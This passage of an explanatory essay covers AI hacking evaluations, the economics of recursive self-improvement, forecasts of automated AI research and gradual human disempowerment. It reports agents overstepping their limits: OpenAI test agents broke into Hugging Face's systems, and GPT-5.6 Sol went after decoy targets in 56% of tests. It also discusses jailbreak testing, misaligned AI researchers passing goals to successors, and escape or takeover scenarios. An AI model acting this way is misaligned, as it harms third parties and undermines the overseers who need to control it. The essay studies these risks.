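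The same skill helps defenders. Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software, and reported that after a month they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of those tests measure the ability to write exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use to the search, and some of the results may reflect that money as much as skill. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

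Time horizons allow a rough comparison between progress in programming and progress in hacking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, such as 80%, where length is the recorded or estimated time skilled people take. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software tasks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures them for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that METR's results imply the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, a rate that would increase it about sevenfold in a year. In February 2026 AISI estimated a similar doubling time for hacking, 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend.

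Similar rates of improvement are consistent with a single underlying capability driving both skills, but they don't prove it, because unrelated skills could also improve together if companies spent more on training for each.

Time horizons are also weak evidence about whole jobs. A model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an hour of anyone's working day, because AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly and easily completes others they find hard. AISI had only six hacking tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and few timings of people doing them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests can't show where it would begin to fail.

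AISI has also built a more realistic test, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. But nobody was defending these networks, and the tests did not penalise the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

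A success rate of 3 in 10 would be hopeless for a programmer, whose employer needs nearly every change to work. An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Real defenders would notice some of the failures and respond, so the true figure would be lower. Still, mistakes often do less harm to an attacker than to a bank, which is a reason to expect some dangerous uses of AI before it can replace programmers.

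### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model is rated "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had, the first OpenAI model to do so. In tests led by experts, Astra had broken through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, but it obliged the company to add safeguards, and work on them delayed parts of Astra's development and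 release.

When OpenAI released Astra two days later, it did not make the model's hacking skill as widely available as its coding skill. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reserved the most advanced security functions for a small group of testers and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In one set of tests that tried to get round this training, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If such safeguards hold, a company can limit a model's use for attacks without reducing the threat to programmers' jobs, even if both dangers come from the same capability.

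Restricting customers doesn't remove the danger from the models' own behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

A more capable model can overstep its instructions less often than a weaker one. When OpenAI set decoy targets beside very hard tasks and switched off its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while the stronger Astra never did. Skill at breaking into computers becomes dangerous when someone misuses it or when the model is misaligned, and being good at code doesn't automatically lead to either.

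Even a successful break-in would fall far short of harming a tenth of humanity. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that the comparison often involved an early version of Mythos Preview, but did not dispute that no catastrophe had occurred. The evidence supports the view that the same skill disrupts programmers' work and creates serious risks to computer security. Extending this to extinction requires further assumptions, for instance that attackers could disable systems on which whole populations depend, or that a misaligned AI could use the skill to escape human control.

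### What a common cause does and does not imply

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether job loss causes catastrophe or merely has the same cause. Suppose AI will turn out to be either strong or weak, with equal probability. Strong AI displaces programmers with probability 0.8 and weak AI with probability 0.1. Strong AI causes a catastrophe with probability 0.10 and weak AI with probability 0.01. Once we know how strong AI is, displacement and catastrophe are independent, so neither makes the other more likely. In 10,000 imaginary worlds, the average numbers would be:

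| | Strong AI | Weak AI | All worlds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worlds | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Displacement | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Catastrophe | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Both | 400 | 5 | 405 |

Catastrophe occurs in 550 of the 10,000 worlds, so its overall probability is 0.055. Someone who sees programmers losing their jobs can rule out the worlds without displacement, which leaves 4,500. Catastrophe occurs in 405 of those, so the probability rises to 0.09. It rises because displacement is a sign that AI is probably strong, even though displacement itself doesn't make any of these worlds more dangerous.

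Now suppose a government forbids companies to lay off programmers, and the law works perfectly. None of the 10,000 worlds now has displacement, but AI is still strong in half of them, and the probability of catastrophe is still 0.055. Programmers' employment would also stop being evidence of how strong AI is, since they would keep their jobs however strong it became. A policy that made strong AI less likely would reduce the probability of both displacement and catastrophe, as would a delay for as long as it lasted.

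The example assumes that displacement does not itself affect the risk of catastrophe. If displacement weakened people's ability to restrain AI companies, for instance, preventing layoffs could make a catastrophe less likely. That causal link would need its own evidence.

### Job losses as a warning sign

In the example, displacement is a good warning sign because it is eight times as likely with strong AI as with weak AI. Real employment figures are less informative, partly because they arrive late. A company has to buy a new system, learn to use it and decide it can leave vacancies unfilled, and researchers then need time to collect and analyse the records. Raymond and Dillon's data, for instance, end in June 2025. If time horizons grow sevenfold in a year, year-old figures reflect the effects of much weaker systems.

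Suppose that, because of this delay, there is only a 0.2 probability that strong AI has visibly displaced programmers by the time we check, while the probability for weak AI is still 0.1. Visible displacement now raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.055 to 0.07, and steady employment lowers it only to about 0.052. Steady employment is then almost no reassurance, because employment also looks steady in most of the worlds with strong AI.

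Job figures can also give false alarms, because interest rates and executives' expectations of AI affect hiring. The complete replacement of programmers would be a much clearer sign, but if Erdil and colleagues are right, it would come after AI had taken over a large share of other office work.

Direct tests of AI's abilities are usually a better guide to the risk from hacking than employment data. In the invented example, anyone who already knows that AI is strong puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.10, and news of job losses doesn't change that estimate. Real tests leave more uncertainty, so employment data can still help to show whether AI can handle the unclear instructions and long-term responsibilities that make up a whole job. That matters much more for forecasts in which AI gradually takes over the work of companies and governments than for forecasts of cyberattacks. When AISI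 reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had completed the simulated network attack, Anthropic had not released the model to the public, so most employers could not have used it to replace a programmer.

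## How automated programming could speed up AI research

Programmers at an AI company write some of the software that goes into its next AI. If AI takes over part of that work, the company may sooner build a better AI, which can then take over more of it. Automated programming would then help cause dangerous AI, rather than just being another effect of the same rising capability. How much it contributes depends on what AI research needs besides code.

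### From writing code to choosing experiments

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training examples came in a different order. She writes a program to reorder them, trains two small models to compare the results, checks whether the difference is real, and decides whether the idea deserves a test on a full-size model. A coding agent can write the program in minutes, but the speed of the chips still limits how fast the models train, and picking a worthwhile idea takes judgement.

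The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, treats coding and choosing experiments as separate skills. The first of the three stages in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) ends with the *automated coder*, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. People would still choose the experiments, but they could set them up much faster.

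The second stage automates the choice of experiments. It requires what the group calls "research taste", the ability to set directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the judgement of the best human researcher and makes all the human researchers unnecessary. How long this takes depends partly on how good AI's judgement already is when the automated coder is developed.

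The third stage, in which AI improves itself, ends at the limits of intelligence. The last milestone before that is superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI that, at virtually all mental work, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. In some of the group's simulations, the superhuman researcher becomes superintelligent within months. In others, progress stalls until the project gets more computing power. The fastest runs usually depend on the AI's judgement improving so quickly that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with the same chips. Programming skill starts the process but has little influence on how far it goes, because by this stage the project can already write more experiments than it has the computing power to run.

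### A choice between engineers and AI

The AI Futures Project has since changed its definition of the automated coder. Under its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company building advanced AI reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is easier to reach than full replacement. Suppose a company completes 100 improvements a month with engineers and AI together, 40 with AI alone and 30 with engineers alone. If it had to choose, it would keep the AI, so it has reached the milestone. But it can keep both, and laying off the engineers would cut its output by 60%.

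Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes a similar test for whole sectors of the economy on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can make any progress on their own. Farming has never reached it because tractors, though they greatly increase the harvest, can't work without people. *Parity* comes next, when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people. *Supremacy* comes last, when removing the people would speed up progress, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. The company in the example has reached parity but is still far from meeting Cotra's earlier definition of full automation, under which dismissing the whole technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%.

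Cotra says she wouldn't be totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy, and otherwise expects it within a couple of years. She thinks parity could follow a couple of years after that, and supremacy within a year of parity. Her test covers all of AI research, including choosing experiments, so AI could pass the AI Futures Project's coding test well before it passes hers.

No company is likely to try either experiment, so forecasters need something they can measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they used to extrapolate time horizons but could not tell what time horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer "uplift", which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track how quickly uplift minus one doubles. If engineers now work three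 times as fast with AI, the next doubling takes uplift from 3 to 5.

### When acceleration sustains itself

AI could give research a single boost without setting off self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what separates the two, and defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster without more human researchers or more computing power.

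Their measure of past progress is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, such methods cut the training needed to match the early language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700. The model then uses *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes, with everything else fixed. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, for example, the elasticity is 0.5. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration combines three elasticities:

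*d + c × r > 1*

- *d* is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. Earlier discoveries can supply better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas.
- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.
- *r* is the effect of AI capability on the rate of new progress.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. Once efficiency has doubled, new gains must be twice as large to keep the growth rate the same. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so steady growth there has required more and more researchers.

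Take two invented cases. In the first, *d* is 0.6, *c* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, so the sum is

0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9.

If efficiency took 12 months to double the first time, it takes nearly 13 months the second time and 24 months the eleventh. AI does help, since the second doubling would take almost 16 months with the direct effect alone. But it doesn't help enough, and the acceleration dies out. In the second case AI is somewhat more useful to researchers, and *r* is 0.8:

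0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.08.

The second doubling now takes just over 11 months and the eleventh takes about 7, even though the number of researchers and chips stays the same. So a modest difference in how much AI helps research determines whether progress slows down or speeds up.

Fast progress does not prove that the sum exceeds 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model and shows that a company with enough staff and chips can progress rapidly below it. Conversely, a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time.

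Burtsev also shows that AI improvement can sustain itself across several companies even when it could not within any one of them. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival, which learns from published papers and new recruits. Each company's own number is below 1, but the number for the pair is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

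### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how useful AI would have to be to cross the threshold. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. They assume that efficiency and companies' research effort have both tripled every year, which gives a return to research of 1. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

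The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If so, the gain per point was even smaller.

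Both the 15% threshold and the 9% estimate are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how much capability raises research effort, and engineers' speed is only a rough substitute for it. The 15% assumes that efficiency triples each year, a figure from a 2024 study of the first phase of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, though faster growth in research spending would raise the threshold again. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that each point has been adding more to productivity than the one before. They conclude that acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so in the near future.

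Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research for the loop to continue. AI might therefore improve quickly at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at running a hospital. The danger could still be large, because success at breaking into a computer is also easy to check.

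The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model takes two steps of five days each, and AI researchers can speed up only the second. However fast they make it, training will never take less than five days. Some methods are also already close to their limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

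The companies' own figures measure different things. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to an Anthropic report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In the same report, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

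None of these figures measures how much faster the AI itself improves. The GitHub figures showed that more code doesn't necessarily mean much more finished software. The 100-fold rise shows that OpenAI finds AI worth spending on, but the share could still be small if it started near zero.

The best outside evidence comes from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it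 was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the warning that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the findings harder to check, but said that revealing the cause of the speed-up could help others go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

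Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public version to have understated the acceleration.

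There are several reasons to doubt that the pace has doubled for good. METR's main benchmark calculation gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

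Much of the acceleration also appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate. He regards the newer internal models as proof that the rate has risen. Those models cover a few months, too short a time to tell whether the increase will last.

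Even a lasting doubling in the pace of progress would not amount to self-sustaining acceleration, because the pace would then stay constant. A better test is whether each new model adds more to research than the one before. Anthropic staff told METR in October that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If fewer than about five index points separate the two models, the reported gain exceeds the 15% per point that Cunningham and colleagues require. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, though. They came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort, and a researcher who works faster may only start waiting for chips sooner.

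### Computing power as a bottleneck

If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments. They might compensate by designing smaller experiments and choosing them more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

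The relevant measure is the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. When it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually achieve very little without more chips.

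Whitfill and Wu's first specification measures computing power directly and gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. Their second specification counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company has ten times as much computing power but its models also need ten times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

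The result determines whether an acceleration lasts. If computing power and thinking are complements, the effect of AI capability on new progress shrinks as AI researchers multiply. In the second invented case, the sum would start at 1.08 and drop below 1 as it fell towards the direct effect of 0.6. If computing power and thinking are substitutes, the sum could stay above 1, as long as good ideas didn't become too hard to find.

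Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which specification is right. The second makes more sense if methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, but it relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training its models, a ratio that comes from one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong.

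The first specification is also less solid than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing another way, its estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though not clearly. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but that understates the change in this one.

METR's more recent assessment inside Anthropic found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

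### Forecasts of automated research

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher, which in their model can do all of AI research, including the coding, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The forecast implies that an automated coder would probably arrive by then too. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

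The forecast is a large change from a few months earlier. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Eli Lifland's own middle estimate was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date after 2085. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was then late 2029, and by April 2026 it was mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put real progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the group's well-known scenario in which AI rapidly takes over research. The group later raised that figure to about 75%.

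METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the change in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. As recently as August, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even their most aggressive model. They extrapolate various trends and get dates for the superhuman researcher from early 2027 to mid-2028. These methods are not independent, since several rely on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's staff. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and admit the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion.

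In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa arrived at a later date. He assumed that AI never automates research completely and that people remain the bottleneck in the rest. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks almost instantly, researchers work 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast, so automating half the tasks doubles their speed and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. In February 2026 Kwa estimated that AI would reach 99% automation in 2032, using educated guesses for most of the inputs. His assumptions are deliberately cautious, but the model still predicts extremely powerful AI by 2035.

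Other forecasts vary just as much. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR pilot study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite both sets of forecasts. The recent evidence supports the earlier dates, but most of it comes from one company and covers less than a year.

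### From faster research to catastrophe

Faster research becomes dangerous when new systems arrive before people have learned to control the old ones. Developers then have less time to test a model for hidden faults and align it before using it to build the next one. Governments fall behind as well. If research doubles in speed, a law that takes two years to pass comes into force after what would previously have been four years of progress.

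Outside reviewers already struggle to keep up with new models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review appeared on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two newer models, according to The Indian Express.

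Automated research would also be dangerous if the AIs doing it had goals of their own, because they could pass those goals on to the successors they design while people understand less and less of the work. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They also expect that China could steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher. Cunningham and colleagues say that a small lead in skill could grow into a large gap in power between companies or countries.

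One objection is that AI could speed up safety work just as much as other research, by writing tests, searching for faults and monitoring other AIs. This would help, but AI has so far improved fastest at tasks with results that are easy to check. Researchers can easily check whether a new method trains a model faster, but not whether the model will behave well once nobody can stop it, so safety research may get the smaller boost.

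Another objection is that the physical world changes slowly. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, argued that scenarios such as AI 2027 require many more practical skills than AI has, and that the world's enormous inertia will delay sweeping change. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays his remarks from the Guardian. Cotra's own account also puts many steps between automated research and a takeover. AI would first have to learn to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and she thinks seizing control would be easy only after that. Inertia is a good reason to expect a delay before AI runs the economy, but it offers less protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker can use AI against a hospital that hasn't adopted it.

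People can also interrupt the loop while they still control the chips. Burtsev's model suggests that testing itself slows the loop, because an improvement cannot speed up research until it is part of a working successor. If each improvement leads to 1.5 more in the next generation, its effect is multiplied by at most 2.25 in a year with two generations and by at most 1.5 in a year with one. Testing each model for longer before using it internally would therefore delay the acceleration, but competition gives companies a reason to shorten the tests.

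### What the loop needs from the job market

The loop requires AI to do research inside a handful of companies, but it doesn't require layoffs anywhere else. The United States had about 1.78 million programmers and software developers in 2025. If AI companies dismissed 10,000 of them, the total would fall by about 0.6%, and the loop doesn't require even those dismissals. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and the company has increased its technical hiring. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could keep employing researchers after AI became able to replace them, because of regulation or because change takes time.

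AI could take over much of the routine programming at banks and retailers while AI research stayed short of chips or good ideas. Programmers would then lose their jobs without AI starting to speed up its own development. A law against layoffs wouldn't prevent that speed-up, since an AI company could obey it and still let its agents do more of the research every month.

Such an acceleration could easily begin without showing up in employment figures, because other employers can't yet use the unreleased models behind Anthropic's faster pace. An AI company that is short of chips may also prefer to use them for its own research, even if selling the computing time to other companies would automate more of their jobs.

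Programmers elsewhere still affect the process indirectly, through money. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips produce better AI. A bank contributes to this loop when it buys a coding agent for its programmers, whether or not it then employs fewer of them.

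## Whether people who lose their economic value also lose political power

When a bank replaces some of its programmers with coding agents, money it used to pay in wages goes to an AI company instead. The programmers lose income and a little influence, since they have less to spend or donate and can no longer threaten to resign. If this happens to a few thousand people, the effect on society is small. Several writers argue that if it happened to nearly everyone, people would lose most of their influence over companies and governments and might never regain it. Job loss would then be one of the causes of an existential catastrophe.

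### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts by observing that economies and governments provide roughly what people want, which it explains in two ways. People exercise deliberate control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, so whoever runs them has to keep workers alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. The paper calls this dependence *implicit* alignment and argues that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

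A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, workers would by default stop being paid, and companies would have less reason to grow coffee for people who couldn't buy it.

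Being needed economically has never guaranteed people political power. Slave owners depended on enslaved people's work but denied them political power. Kulveit and colleagues concede that governments have seized property and driven people to genocide while still relying on human labour. They argue only that a system that needs people eventually collapses if it fails to meet their basic needs, and that AI could remove that constraint.

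### What changes when AI does the work

Companies would hand work over to AI for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI doesn't tire, and a company can copy it as often as it can afford the chips, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers pay social security contributions for people and nothing comparable for AIs. If AI also came to make better decisions about investments and suppliers, a company that insisted on human judgement would lose business to rivals that didn't. Strikes would stop working at about the same time, because an employer with AI workers could keep operating without the strikers.

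People might also become less competitive before AI can do their jobs, because employers stop training them, and they stop training themselves, for work they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. The fall in hiring of junior programmers may be an early case, but AI may explain only part of it, and companies may resume training if their expectations turn out to be wrong.

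The danger could remain even while wages are good. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Governments depend on people for money, and this affects what they spend it on. Suppose educating a child costs a government €100,000 and adds €150,000 to the taxes she pays over her life. Even a finance minister with no interest in children then has a reason to build schools. If AI does the work she would have done, her education adds nothing to tax revenue, and whether the school is built depends on what voters want or on the minister's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers historically led states to provide public education and extend political rights. They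 count autocrats' investment in education among the forces that produced democracy in South Korea and Taiwan two generations later.

A ruler also needs police officers and soldiers, who come from the population and can refuse to fire on it. Autonomous weapons would make the ruler depend less on their consent, and AI surveillance might detect a protest while people were still organising it. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. If AI drafted and interpreted legislation, the law could become so complicated that citizens couldn't use it without AI.

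Culture depends on people in a similar way. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give a harmless early example in Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

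### Why one institution may not rescue another

If the economy stopped providing for people, voters could make the government tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people's income would then depend on the state remaining responsive to them. Governments now get much of their money from citizens, which gives citizens some leverage. After such a reform, the government would have leverage over citizens, because it would provide their income while needing them less than ever.

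Companies could also use their profits to influence the state. The tobacco industry spent decades shaping policy and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same with far more money. Giving the state power to protect people from AI-made propaganda might help, but it would also let officials decide what people may say.

People could lose both their economic value and their political power without anyone planning it or any AI disobeying, if each company or ministry does what looks sensible at the time. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making individual AIs safe is not enough, since an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still put the owner's neighbours out of work.

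The direction of these incentives is better established than their strength. Pensioners, for example, do no paid work and many live on public money, yet governments try to please them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and any government that wanted to cancel an election would need human police to enforce the decision. A society in which almost nobody worked would lack both protections. It is also uncertain whether AI will replace that much work, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

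### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose economic influence while growing richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. Suppose that people decide how to spend €90 of every €100 in an economy, and AI systems decide the other €10. People's spending then doubles to €180, while spending by AI systems grows to €1,820. People can buy twice as much, but their share of all spending has fallen from 90% to 9%. Most companies would then work for AI customers, building data centres and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries around them.

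In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo gets a similar result from a model of economic growth with no politics in it. He assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, labour's share of national income converges to zero. He still expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI, but they would no longer grow as fast as the economy.

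In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Competition for land shows how this could happen without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a farmer can earn €1,000 a year from a hectare of wheat, and a data centre operator offers €50,000 a year to rent it. Owners will rent their fields to data centres until food becomes so scarce that growing it is equally profitable. People with ordinary incomes might then be unable to afford bread, even though entertainment and other products of cheap AI could cost almost nothing. Supply chains for medicines and spare parts might also shut down if the people who needed them accounted for too little of total demand.

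Kulveit and colleagues think hunger on this scale could end in extinction because the loss of influence would be global and permanent. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and go extinct as a result. He put most of that probability in the 2030s and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's judgement, and few other forecasts in the field are as specific about such a long chain of events.

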